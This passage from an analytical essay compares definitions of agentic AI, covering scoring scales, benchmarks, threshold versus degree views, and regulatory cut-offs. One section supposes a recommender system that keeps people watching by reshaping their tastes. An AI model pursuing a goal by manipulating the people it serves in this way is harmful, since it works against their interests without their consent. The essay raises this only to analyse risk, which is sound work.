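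Chan and colleagues also use the list to separate agency from autonomy, which they treat as closest to directness of impact. They conclude that many factory robots are autonomous but do not have agency, because they run for long periods without an operator, but only inside the factory, and affect nothing except the product. The conclusion seems right, but these reasons are not on their list. A robot that welds a car door changes the physical world without a human intervening, so its directness of impact is high, and none of the four characteristics concerns being confined to a building. A better reason is underspecification, since the robot has nothing left to work out if engineers have programmed every movement.

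The words "designed or trained" cause a similar problem. Chan and colleagues themselves point out that agency can emerge without anyone building it in. Developers at the time trained language models only to predict the next token, then found that the models could carry out tasks with many steps. Under a literal reading of the definition of long-term planning, such a model would score low however well it planned. The definition works better as a description of what a system does than of what its developers intended.

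### What people already call agentic

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) is about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. Many definitions of agentic AI already existed, so instead of adding another, Kapoor and colleagues identified the factors that make a system count as more agentic under existing definitions, including those of the white paper and of Chan and colleagues. They sorted these factors into three clusters.

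**Environment and goals.** A system is more agentic if it operates in a more complex environment or pursues complex goals without being told how. An environment is more complex if it includes many tasks and domains, several stakeholders, long time horizons or unexpected changes.

**User interface and supervision.** A system is more agentic if people can instruct it in ordinary language and if it acts on their behalf with less supervision.

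**System design.** A system is more agentic if it uses tools, or techniques such as dividing a goal into subgoals and reflecting on its own output. It is also more agentic if a language model decides what the program does next.

The first cluster is mostly familiar, but it refers to systems "operating in" a complex environment, whether or not they achieve anything there. Taken literally, the clock on the trading floor would count as more agentic because of where it is. The remark about ordinary language is also doubtful. A purchasing system that takes orders in a chat window would count as more agentic than one that takes the same orders through a web form, even if both did the same thing afterwards.

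System design, which has no counterpart in the 2023 definition, has the practical advantage that an engineer can often check it by reading the code. A workflow where a programmer has fixed the order of the model calls counts as less agentic than a loop where the model chooses each step. But an agentic design doesn't guarantee that a system achieves more, and the best evidence of this comes from Kapoor and colleagues' own work.

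Kapoor and colleagues tested several agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, running each agent five times. An agent called LATS, which explores alternative solutions and reflects on its mistakes, solved 88.0 per cent of the problems with GPT-4 and cost about 134 dollars per run. GPT-4 on its own solved 89.6 per cent for less than 2 dollars. Calling GPT-4 again whenever its answer failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time, solved 93.2 per cent for 2.45 dollars. LATS has the most agentic design of the three, but by a definition based on what a system achieves, it had no advantage on these problems. They allow that planning and reflection may help with harder programming tasks.

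WebArena is a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of real websites. In 2024 the leading agent, STeP, completed 35.8 per cent of them, more than twice as many as the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written procedures for specific kinds of task. To find a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, for example, STeP added the user's name to the web address in a fixed pattern, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. STeP achieved more than its rivals partly because it had less to work out, so its score was a poor guide to its underspecification or adaptability.

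Kapoor and colleagues describe a spectrum of supervision. A data analyst might use a chatbot to help find errors and check everything it writes. She might let an agent write and run the code for her charts, and step in only if something looks wrong. Or she might give an agent data on house sales, ask how much a swimming pool adds to the price, and leave every choice of method to it. Most benchmarks test only the extremes, a chatbot answering questions or an agent working without help, which can make a system look much less useful than it is. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on some hard programming problems from 0 to over 86 per cent.

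### Four scales and a matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave each of their four dimensions a scale from 0 to 5, which neither of these lists does. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels of driving automation. Three of the scales are as follows.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Can do no task |
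| 1 | Does a single task by itself | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a complex sequence of actions | Masters a family of similar tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in domains that need different abilities |
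| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Covers most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit | Covers all human cognitive work |

The fourth dimension, efficacy, is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. Its level depends on two factors, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine in a matrix: how much the agent can change and the kind of environment it acts in. A simulated environment, such as a computer game, has firm boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles objects itself, and people may be unable to undo the results.

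| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it only observes) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little, usually locally and temporarily | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A good deal, with lasting effects | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Almost everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For example, a chatbot that gives advice has a small effect through the people who read it, so its efficacy is 2. A robot arm with a few permitted movements also has a small effect, but on physical objects, so its efficacy is 3. Below the top row, each step down or to the right adds one point. Total control of a simulated world therefore gives the same score as a little control over physical objects. That is a judgement about what matters to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the numbers as rough guides and expect some uses to need different weights, or additional factors such as the speed of an action and whether anyone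 can reverse it.

A more awkward gap in the matrix is that none of its three columns fits a program that transfers money between bank accounts. Such a program isn't in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and touches no tangible object. The same is true of much of what language-model agents do, such as sending emails, deleting files and buying plane tickets. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated column and raise its score because it can also operate other software directly. A fourth column for consequential digital environments would make the matrix clearer.

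They also suggest that efficacy could be measured by empowerment, a quantity from research on artificial life and robotics that describes an agent's capacity to influence what its own sensors will detect later. Their version runs from 0, for an agent that can only observe, to 1, and a value of about a third separates a small effect from an intermediate one. This resembles Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses in future. Empowerment has a weakness as a measure of danger, because a program that sends a customer's savings to the wrong account and receives no feedback has barely changed what it will sense.

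The table below gives the scores mentioned earlier for four systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each row as a four-cornered shape, which they call an agentic profile.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

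The table illustrates the method but is not a guide to current agents, because the language models scored here are from 2022 to 2024 and AlphaGo is older. Waymo's car scores 4 on everything except generality, because it does a dangerous physical job with little help but cannot do any other job. AlphaGo plays a whole game without guidance, but its moves affect nothing outside the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 and scores one point higher on everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the change to tools and stronger reasoning.

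Some of the scores are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 for goal complexity, the level at which a system breaks goals into subgoals, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. AlphaGo scores only 2, because winning at Go is a single goal, however many moves it takes. The 2023 definition uses the same term for a different property, how hard a goal would be for a human, and by that standard beating the world's best Go players is far more complex than most of what people asked of ChatGPT-3.5.

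The scale also leaves little room above current systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 4 for goal complexity, and a system reaches 5 only by generating its own goals. An agent that could follow a plan a hundred times as long would still score 4 if it kept to the goals people gave it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention measuring the length of the tasks a system can complete, compared with the effort the same tasks take humans, which would show the difference.

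### What each list adds and drops

The table below shows where each property appears. A dash means that a list gives it no place of its own.

| Property | 2023 definition | Chan and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the goal | Goal complexity | – | Environment and goals | Goal complexity |
| Range of tasks | Goal complexity | – | Environment and goals | Generality |
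| Complexity of the surroundings | Environmental complexity | – | Environment and goals | – |
| Long time horizons | Environmental complexity | Long-term planning | Environment and goals | Goal complexity |
| Coping with surprises | Adaptability | – | Environment and goals | – |
| Working without supervision | Independent execution | Directness of impact | User interface and supervision | Autonomy |
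| Finding its own method | – | Underspecification | Environment and goals | Partly autonomy |
| Having an objective at all | Assumed | Goal-directedness | Assumed | Goal complexity above 0 |
| Effect on the world | – | Directness of impact | – | Efficacy |
| How engineers built it | – | – | System design | – |

Supervision is the only property in the table for which every list has an entry mainly about it. This supports the earlier suggestion that supervision is what distinguishes agenticness from intelligence.

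The 2023 definition has no component for effect on the world. Shavit and colleagues treat physical consequences only as raising the stakes, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a system must be able to influence an environment to be an agent. Chan and colleagues also make effect central, but their "directness of impact" measures only whether there is a human between the system and its effect. Two programs that move money without asking anyone rate the same, even if one moves a cent and the other a million dollars. Efficacy is the only entry in the table that accounts for the size of the effect.

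Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not treat adaptability as a separate dimension. They say that advanced agents adapt their strategies as circumstances change, and they mention Waymo's ability to handle unexpected situations when explaining its autonomy score, but none of their levels requires adaptability. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), which uses their four dimensions to define the agents it discusses, lists reliable adaptation as part of goal complexity. Without a separate score for adaptability, two agents can have identical profiles even if one of them stops working whenever a website changes its layout, a difference that would matter to a company planning to leave an agent unsupervised for a month.

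Some lists have more than four components. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compared the attributes named in 21 works and identified temporal coherence, from Bent's five-part list, as unique, though it found that other authors discuss memory in different words. EY's *Simply explained*, a consultancy's guide for business leaders, adds generality and impact to the four components of the 2023 definition. Impact covers a system's effect on the world, which the 2023 definition leaves out. But listing generality separately makes its overlap with goal complexity more obvious, and six scores are harder to combine than four.

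### An adviser and a program that moves money

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars. The difference between the lists is clearer if the adviser that carries out transactions is also the simpler system.

Suppose a bank runs two systems. The first, the adviser, reads a family's accounts, the tax rules and the financial news, plans for a retirement thirty years away, and revises the plan when the law changes. It can't move money, so the family has to place every trade. The second, the sweeper, checks a million customers' current accounts each night and, without anyone's approval, moves anything above 5,000 dollars into savings. It does nothing else.

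Under the 2023 definition, the adviser is more adaptable than the sweeper and has a more complex goal and environment. Its score for independent execution depends on what its goal is. If the goal is to give good advice, the adviser achieves it unaided, as the sweeper does its own job. The adviser then scores at least as high as the sweeper on every component, so it is more agentic however the components are weighted. If the goal is a well-invested pension, the adviser needs a person for every trade, and the sweeper scores higher on independent execution.

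The adviser is also more agentic than the sweeper on Kapoor and colleagues' clusters, except for supervision. The adviser plans, uses tools, and has a language model decide what it looks at next, while the sweeper follows a one-line rule.

Neither the adviser nor the sweeper is more agentic overall on Chan and colleagues' list. The adviser ranks higher on underspecification and long-term planning, while the sweeper ranks higher on directness of impact. What Chan and colleagues say about factory robots suggests that they would call the sweeper autonomous but say it lacks agency.

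On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the adviser might score 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality, while the sweeper might score 1 for both. The adviser's efficacy is about 2, like that of ChatGPT-3.5, because it works through people. The sweeper doesn't fit any column of the efficacy matrix, but the physical column is the closest because there is no human in between. That gives it a 3, or a 4 if one thinks that a million accounts make its effect more than minor. So neither system scores higher on all three scales.

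The sweeper could easily do more harm than the adviser. If someone typed 500 instead of 5,000, many customers' rent payments would fail before they learned of the mistake. The family can still reject bad advice from the adviser. A manager who can add an approval step to only one of the two systems should probably choose the sweeper, even though the adviser is more agentic under the 2023 definition.

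That doesn't prove that effect on the world belongs in the definition. The sweeper is ordinary banking software, and it would be odd to call it highly agentic because it handles a lot of money. But without effect on the world, the definition can miss an important change when the same system moves to a new setting. Suppose the bank lets the adviser trade by itself, first with pretend money on a perfect copy of the stock exchange and then with the family's savings. The goal is as hard as before, the environment is as complex, and the adviser needs no more help. None of the four components of the 2023 definition changes, so the adviser is equally agentic in both settings. Yet its directness of impact, the change that matters most to the family, goes from almost nothing to nearly complete, and its efficacy rises too. People who use the 2023 definition to decide on precautions therefore have to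 keep a separate record of what a system can reach.

### Which list suits which purpose

Chan and colleagues wrote their list to forecast harm, and it works best when the harm comes from a method that nobody chose. They recall that AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that seemed confusing at the time. A system that is free to find its own method can consider solutions that people would have missed, but those solutions may not be welcome. Their main example is a social media site's recommendation system. Suppose its makers train it to keep people watching over many months. It could do this by learning what each person likes, or by changing the person's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. The harm would come from the accumulated effect of recommendations that are each trivial. Two items on the list, underspecification and long-term planning, draw attention to this risk,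 while a list based on the difficulty of goals might not.

The list is less useful for harms that don't depend on agency. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. An algorithm used by so many landlords could do that even if it did no planning and a landlord approved every figure. They also acknowledge that many harms people attribute to social media don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods.

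For comparing what systems can do, the 2023 definition is a better starting point, because its components concern success and don't depend on permissions or the amount of money at stake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate scale for generality is also useful. The comparison should leave out system design, given how LATS performed. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark that claims to measure a broad ability should include tasks that developers couldn't prepare for, and they found that only 5 of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined made suitable provision for this. Their clusters are more helpful for deciding which systems to include in a study of agents, where the aim is to match how people already use the word.

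Regulators have to decide what to require of each system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles suit this purpose best because they attach a different kind of rule to each dimension. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy determines how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how people can check the work. They can compare a document summariser's output with human-written summaries, but they may need better tools to judge a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality helps to decide whether one sector's regulator can handle the system or several must cooperate.

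Profiles also allow rules that depend on two dimensions at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust. A single degree of agenticness couldn't express that rule. But a profile can go out of date quickly. New tools, a memory or a few hundred million users can change an agent's scores while the underlying model stays the same, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that it is unclear when one agent has become a different agent. They recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. They also admit that researchers still have to develop and validate ways to measure the four dimensions, so for now two regulators could give the same agent different scores.

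*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists three dimensions of agency: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. It proposes to measure and control them through the model's internal representations instead of relying on an assessor's judgement. Regulators could then cap an agent's agency, and insurers could base their premiums on it. But none of the three dimensions covers what the agent can affect, so an agent could score high on all of them and pose little risk because it only acts in a video game. The proposal partly makes up for this by setting different limits in different domains, but someone would still have to judge how much damage an agent could do in each.

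## Whether agency is a matter of degree, and where it begins

Anyone who wants to cap an AI system's agency, or insure against it, has to know which systems have any. Most of the lists above include degrees of agency but no starting point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are an exception. They hold that something is not an agent if it has no goal or no way to influence an environment.

There are three main views. On the degree view, agency is a spectrum, and no line marks where it begins. On the threshold view, a system must meet a minimum before it makes sense to ask how agentic it is. On the structural view, agency begins when engineers connect a model to tools in an agent loop, and it does not come in levels.

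### The degree view

The best-known version is in the 2023 white paper. Written out in steps, it goes as follows.

1. Agenticness consists of several properties, each of which comes in amounts.
2. No clear line separates the systems that have enough of these properties to be "agents" from the systems that have too little.
3. If no clear line separates two groups, they differ only in degree.
4. Therefore agents differ from other AI systems only in degree.

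Shavit and colleagues state the first two steps and call agenticness "a property rather than a category". They don't state the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The first premise is true of all four components in the 2023 definition, but it allows for a starting point. A towel can be more or less wet, but a dry towel isn't wet at all. Similarly, a system that needs help with every step has no independent execution, even though systems that need less help have it to different degrees.

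The white paper illustrates the second premise with GPT-4, which it could not clearly place on either side. But GPT-4 is a model, and what people call an agent is usually a model together with a scaffold. The same GPT-4 could answer one question in a chat window or spend an hour in a loop with a web browser. There could be a clear line between those two systems even though they use the same model. Someone who thinks agency is a matter of degree can reply that the systems people build on GPT-4 also form a gradual series, from no tools to many. That reply has to be tested on cases.

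The third premise is false, because two things can differ in kind without a sharp line between them. Horses and herrings are different kinds of animal, yet both descend from a common ancestor through generations that each barely differed from the last. A sharp line also doesn't prove a difference in kind. The law treats a person as a minor until midnight on a certain birthday and as an adult afterwards, though the person barely changes at that moment.

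The degree view does not need the third premise if it claims only that, once we know how much of each component a system has, calling it an "agent" adds no information. To refute this, someone would have to find a yes-or-no fact about systems that those amounts leave out.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, prefers degrees for a different reason, which is that they keep the field open to diverse approaches. When he found himself in conversations about whether certain systems counted as "agents", he proposed using the adjective "agentic" instead, so that people could work on agentic systems of every degree and newcomers could start with a simple one and improve it. *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong* (Ng, 2024) draws on the history of machine learning. About twenty years earlier, statistics departments at several universities said that machine learning wasn't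 really statistics, and Ng thinks this is one reason the subject grew up mostly in computer science. People in machine learning were more welcoming, and their introductory courses include linear regression, which was already in use in the early 1800s.

That is a good argument for a way of talking, but it would be just as good if agents were sharply distinct from other software, because a research field can welcome work on both. Ng accepts that prompting a model once is clearly not an agent, and that a system that takes high-level instructions, plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is one. He calls the cases in between a gray zone, which is compatible with a threshold that has a blurred edge.

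He also liked "agentic" because mainly technical people used it, so an article containing the word was less likely to be marketing. He added "for now!", and consultancies such as EY have since started using the word.

### The threshold view

Bent accepts that agenticness is a spectrum but thinks the word "agent" has become too broad to be useful, and so sets a minimum that a system must meet before it counts as an agent.

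1. "Agent" is useful to researchers and policymakers only if some systems clearly fall outside it.
2. A system falls outside it unless the system has a measurable effect on its environment, pursues goals, and keeps track of the state of its environment.
3. Systems that meet all three requirements still differ greatly from one another.
4. Therefore we should first check whether a system meets the requirements, and then grade how agentic it is.

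The grading uses five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Each has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. For temporal coherence, a smart-home system that remembers recent preferences is at the threshold level, and a personal assistant that keeps track of tasks across conversations is intermediate. The advanced example is a hypothetical research system that can connect an approach that failed months ago with one that worked last week.

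The first premise is reasonable, but it supports having some minimum, not this one in particular. The requirements have to earn their place separately.

Bent requires an agent's actions to alter the environment "meaningfully and persistently" in a way that somebody can observe or measure, and says that basic chatbots don't qualify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set a minimum, but they credit ChatGPT-3.5 with some efficacy because its answers influence people. If a woman sells her house on a chatbot's advice, the effect is lasting, but she made the sale. A requirement like Bent's needs a rule for effects that happen through a person's actions, and Bent doesn't supply one.

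Bent requires an agent to plan and carry out several steps, with goals that adapt to the environment instead of being "fixed optimization targets". Taken strictly, that would exclude one of Bent's own examples of an agent, a robot vacuum cleaner with a single cleaning objective. The requirement makes more sense if the system must adapt how it reaches its goal, as the robot does when it goes round a chair to clean the rest of the floor.

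Bent excludes static expert systems, which apply rules from human experts, partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and by Bent's account the vacuum cleaner can't improve with experience either.

The ban on stateless systems is the hardest requirement to apply. Bent's example of a stateless system is a model that processes each input independently, without context or memory. Every language model is stateless in this sense, so the ban has to apply to the model and scaffold together, or there would be no language-model agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that the earlier steps of the conversation give an agent the short-term memory it needs for its current goal.

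Bent also says that awareness of state should persist "between interactions", and whether a system meets this requirement depends on what counts as an interaction. If each command is an interaction, the coding agent that repaired a program with forty commands qualifies, because the result of one command is in the prompt when the model chooses the next. Only this reading gives a sensible answer, because if an interaction is a whole session with a user, a system that starts each session afresh is stateless and therefore not an agent, no matter how many bugs it fixes during the session.

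Where the conversation history is stored shouldn't determine whether a system is a chatbot or an agent, either. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for developers, explains that developers can let OpenAI's main programming interface carry the conversation from one request to the next, or manage the history themselves. The model can receive exactly the same text in both cases.

A workable rule would be that a system has state if information about earlier events is available when it chooses an action and can change that choice. The information could be in the prompt, in saved notes, or in the half-repaired program. A chatbot answering a single question has no earlier events to draw on, but one that is forty messages into a conversation has state, so if it isn't an agent, it must be because it lacks a goal or an effect.

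Three of Bent's five dimensions correspond closely to the three requirements, so the threshold view is in practice the degree view with a minimum score on some of the scales. The minimums for goals and effect aren't arbitrary, because a system needs a goal to have something to succeed at and some effect to have a means of succeeding. But a "meaningful" effect has to be more than zero, and someone has to decide how much more.

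Philosophers have proposed minimums that exclude far more. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) and *Transforming Agency* (2024) both require a minimal agent to be an individual distinct from its environment, to be the source of its interactions with that environment, and to have norms. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* takes the last condition to mean that specific goals guide the system's behaviour, as they do for any coding agent with a bug to fix. *Transforming Agency* takes it to mean that the system generates its own norms or goals, and concludes that a language model does not. It also argues that a language model fails the individuality condition because it is not the product of its own activity. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that agents built on language models struggle to satisfy any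 criteria of agency. These are serious claims about what a language model is, but if engineers reserved the word "agent" for systems that meet a condition nothing on the market meets, they could not use it to tell a coding agent from a chatbot.

### The structural view

In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego argue that grading autonomy at all is an error, which they call the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. They are postgraduate researchers at a law centre in London and an engineering school in Paris.

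1. A language model by itself only produces text, so it has no agency, however advanced it is.
2. A model in an agent loop with tools does act, because software carries out what the model requests and returns the result.
3. A system either has such a loop or doesn't.
4. Therefore agency begins with the loop, and "levels of autonomy" treat a difference in kind as a difference in degree.

They contrast a very large, up-to-date model that only generates text, which they say has zero agency, with a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can write to a database. They object to any scale that puts a chatbot and a system like the smaller model on one line and separates them only by how much a human is present.

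The complaint about such scales is a good one. Suppose a company's computer automatically runs a model every night to summarize the news, and nobody reads the summaries. No human is involved, so the system would rank near the top of a scale of human absence, even though it only saves summaries to a disk. The 2023 definition avoids this mistake because it doesn't rest on independence alone.

The second premise combines tools and a loop, which can occur separately. A program might let a model choose one tool, run it, and stop without showing the model the result. Another might pass a draft back and forth between two models that have no tools. Osmond and Jego require both, and the best reason to do so is that a system needs both for the results of its actions in the world to affect what it does next.

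If that is the reason, agency began long before language models, since thermostats also have this kind of feedback. To exclude thermostats, Osmond and Jego would have to rely on another part of their definition, such as planning or taking several steps, and both are matters of degree.

The third premise is true of the program but implies little about what the system does. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product teams, illustrates the agent loop with the request "What's the capital of the USA". A model can answer that without a tool, so the loop may end after one query, with the same answer any chatbot would give. With a harder request, the same code might run for hundreds of steps. Agents' tools also vary widely. One of the guide's sample agents can only look up the weather, while a company's agent might be able to delete customer records.

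There is still a case for a difference in kind. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* notes that developers often set a maximum number of iterations to keep control of an agent. If the limit is one model query, the model can request an action but never receives the result. With a limit of two, it can use the result of the first action to choose the second, so it can correct a mistake or make another because of the first. No single query, however clever, could replace this ability. Raising the limit to three, or even three hundred, only extends it.

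Whether feedback reaches a system is a yes-or-no fact, of a kind the degree view would have to do without. But that is no reason to reject levels of agency above this starting point. Whether a person has children is also a yes-or-no fact, and it is still informative to know how many they have.

Osmond and Jego themselves write in terms of degree. They call the small model with access to a database "highly agentic", and write that a group of models that exchange messages without tools or a loop may have "very limited real-world agency". Their proposed definition also requires "minimal human intervention". They could reply that these phrases describe how much damage a system can do rather than how much agency it has, but that is a strained reading of "highly agentic".

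They also explain autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution. On that account, the coding agent was not autonomous while the developer approved all forty commands, and became autonomous when she turned approvals off, even though the loop was the same in both runs. If she had required approval for only twenty of the forty, the agent would presumably have been partly autonomous, which fits the view that autonomy comes in levels.

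### How developers draw the line

The most influential structural distinction comes from *Building effective agents*, which the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for Anthropic in December 2024, after the company had worked with dozens of teams. They divide what they call agentic systems into workflows and agents. In a workflow, programmers set in advance the path that the models and tools follow. In an agent, the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use. A program that writes marketing copy and then translates it is a workflow, while one that receives a bug report and decides which files to open is an agent.

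Anthropic thus uses "agent" for one kind of system and "agentic" for a wider group, which includes the simple workflows that Ng wanted to welcome. Anthropic also draws the line between workflows and agents in a different place from Osmond and Jego. Its line depends on whether the programmer or the model decides the next step, and some loops count as workflows. In the workflow Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer, one model call writes something and another criticises it, repeatedly. One of Anthropic's examples is a search task in which the evaluator decides whether to search again. By Osmond and Jego's definition this looks like an agent, because a model with tools decides whether to continue.

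The other workflow patterns also differ in how much they leave to the model. With routing, the model only picks one of several prepared paths, such as refunds or technical support. With orchestrator-workers, a central model divides a task into parts that nobody defined in advance and hands them to other model calls. Anthropic recommends this for coding products that change many files at once, and such a system seems to direct its own process. Agency therefore increases fairly smoothly from the translation program to the coding agent, as one would expect from the Hugging Face levels.

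These borderline cases don't make the distinction between workflows and agents much less useful to engineers, who can apply it without knowing the exact boundary. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. For many applications it recommends neither, because a single good model call is cheaper and usually enough.

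OpenAI has published two rules for developers that don't quite agree. According to OpenAI's practical guide, an application isn't an agent unless a language model controls how the work proceeds, which rules out simple chatbots and programs that label a text as positive or negative. The tutorial *Building agents* instead contrasts a system that answers questions, which "you can't really call" an agent, with one that takes action through other systems. The rules conflict on a research assistant that runs fifty searches of its own choosing and then writes a report. It controls how its work proceeds, but it gives the user only an answer to a question. They also conflict on a program that always uses a model to sort an email into one of two folders, because the program takes action but the model controls almost nothing.

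### Six cases

The table applies the three views and Anthropic's terms to six systems. The chatbot with a web search looks up yesterday's football result and reports it. The fixed workflow drafts a reply to each customer complaint, translates it and emails it. In the loop without tools, one model writes a poem and another criticises it until the second finds no more faults.

| Case | Degree view (2023 definition) | Threshold view (Bent) | Structural view (Osmond and Jego) | Anthropic's terms |
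|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chatbot answer | Very little agenticness | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agentic system |
| Chatbot with one web search | Slightly more | Probably not | Depends on whether it could search again | Not an agentic system |
| Fixed workflow | Works alone, adapts poorly | Probably not | Not an agent | Workflow |
| Coding agent in a loop | A great deal | Agent | Agent | Agent |
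| AlphaGo | Hard goal, narrow environment | Probably an agent | Not as worded | Not covered |
| Loop without tools | Little | Unclear | Not an agent | Workflow |

The views agree about the two fairly clear cases, the coding agent and the single answer. In the other four, the verdict often depends on a detail that the view doesn't specify.

Watching a chatbot search the web can't always reveal whether it has an agent loop. Suppose two chatbots each run one search and give the same answer. In the first, a programmer's script always searches once and passes the results to the model. In the second, the model requested the search and could have requested another if the results had been useless. The two records might be identical, but only the second chatbot has an agent loop. One could tell them apart by returning useless results for the first search and checking whether either chatbot searches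 again, which is the kind of experiment that Kenton and colleagues' test requires. OpenAI's built-in search makes the difference even harder to see, because it runs on OpenAI's computers and the developer receives an answer that already takes the results into account.

The fixed workflow has a lasting effect, since its email can't be undone once a customer has read it. But it fails Bent's requirement for goals because the programmer did the planning. If a model replaced the last step and chose between emailing, telephoning and issuing a refund, it would be less clear that the system failed the requirement, and there is no obvious point at which the system would be doing enough of the planning to pass.

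AlphaGo plans many moves ahead, keeps track of the board and changes it. Although it acts only inside a game, Bent counts the characters of Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on language models, as agents with intermediate or advanced interaction with their environment. If a simulated town is enough, a Go board should be too. AlphaGo's fixed goal of winning counts against it, but the vacuum cleaner's goal is just as fixed. Osmond and Jego's wording excludes AlphaGo because it calls no external tools, but this seems to be an accident of their having written about language models. AlphaGo replies to its opponent's move and then sees the opponent's response, so it has the feedback that makes the loop matter. If placing a stone counts as using a tool, AlphaGo is an agent on the structural view as well.

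Whether two models writing a poem together have agency depends on whether one treats them as one system or two. If they are separate, the writer produces a draft, receives a response from outside and revises, but if they are one system, they affect only their own text. Bent allows abstract environments, including spaces of mathematical theorems, so a pair of models working on a proof might qualify while the same code working on a sonnet did not. Most people would want to treat the two cases alike.

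The cases favour the view that agency has a threshold and varies by degree above it. A system crosses the threshold when it has a goal and the results of its actions can change what it does next in pursuit of that goal. Above the threshold, systems differ in the length of their tasks, the range of their tools, the difficulty of their goals and the amount of help they need. The threshold is so low that a thermostat meets it, which may be why Shavit and colleagues could do without one. They were writing about systems that a user might trust with a credit card, so they did not need a theory of agency to exclude thermostats.

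### Where to put a cut-off

People who ask for a clear definition of an agent often want to know which systems a rule should cover. That is a separate question, and the answer can be a precise number even if there is no natural boundary at that point. The risk of a stroke rises gradually with blood pressure, but doctors diagnose high blood pressure above a certain reading because they have to decide whom to treat.

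A cut-off can mark a real difference between systems and still be in the wrong place for its purpose. Imagine a company with 200 systems that run a model in an agent loop, 180 of which can only look things up. The company wants to make a named employee responsible for watching each risky system. If it counts every system with an agent loop as risky, it has to assign someone to all 200, including the weather agent, and the employees will soon stop paying attention. It would have at most 20 to watch if it counted only systems that can spend money or delete records without approval. That rule would be better for this purpose, even though it might leave out a research assistant with more agenticness than any system it covers.

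A conference that wants papers on agents could reasonably include all 200. Researchers reporting results may not need a cut-off. Bent asks them to say which dimensions of agenticness they are studying and to what degree, which is more informative than the word "agent". Bent also admits that nobody has yet developed good quantitative measures for the thresholds.

Precise cut-offs are easy to apply but easy to get round. If a rule covered every system that can make more than ten tool calls in a row, developers could cap one system at ten and have a second system continue the work. A vaguer standard, such as "works for long periods without supervision", is harder to evade but leaves more to argue about. Which is better depends on whether evasion or uncertainty would do more harm.

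Osmond and Jego's strongest argument is about where to set the cut-off on a scale of agency. They worry that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the highest levels, the rules won't cover a simpler agent that has a loop and tools but only one model and no lasting memory. That would be a bad result, but regulators can prevent it by lowering the cut-off while keeping the scale.

Shavit and colleagues expect precautions to increase with agenticness, and some can do so without a cut-off. For example, a company can test a system for longer the more it will do unattended. Other precautions, such as an off switch, are either present or absent, so someone has to decide which systems must have them.

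## Whether the degree can be measured

Precautions can increase with agenticness only if someone can tell how agentic a system is. Shavit and colleagues illustrated each of the four components with a comparison, such as one between a chess program and a universal board-game player, but gave no units. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores from 0 to 5 are based on their own judgement. MacDermott and colleagues offer a calculation, but it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, which is not one of the four components. Since 2023, however, researchers have built tests, mostly for other purposes, that come close to measuring three of the components.

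### Goal complexity and the time horizon

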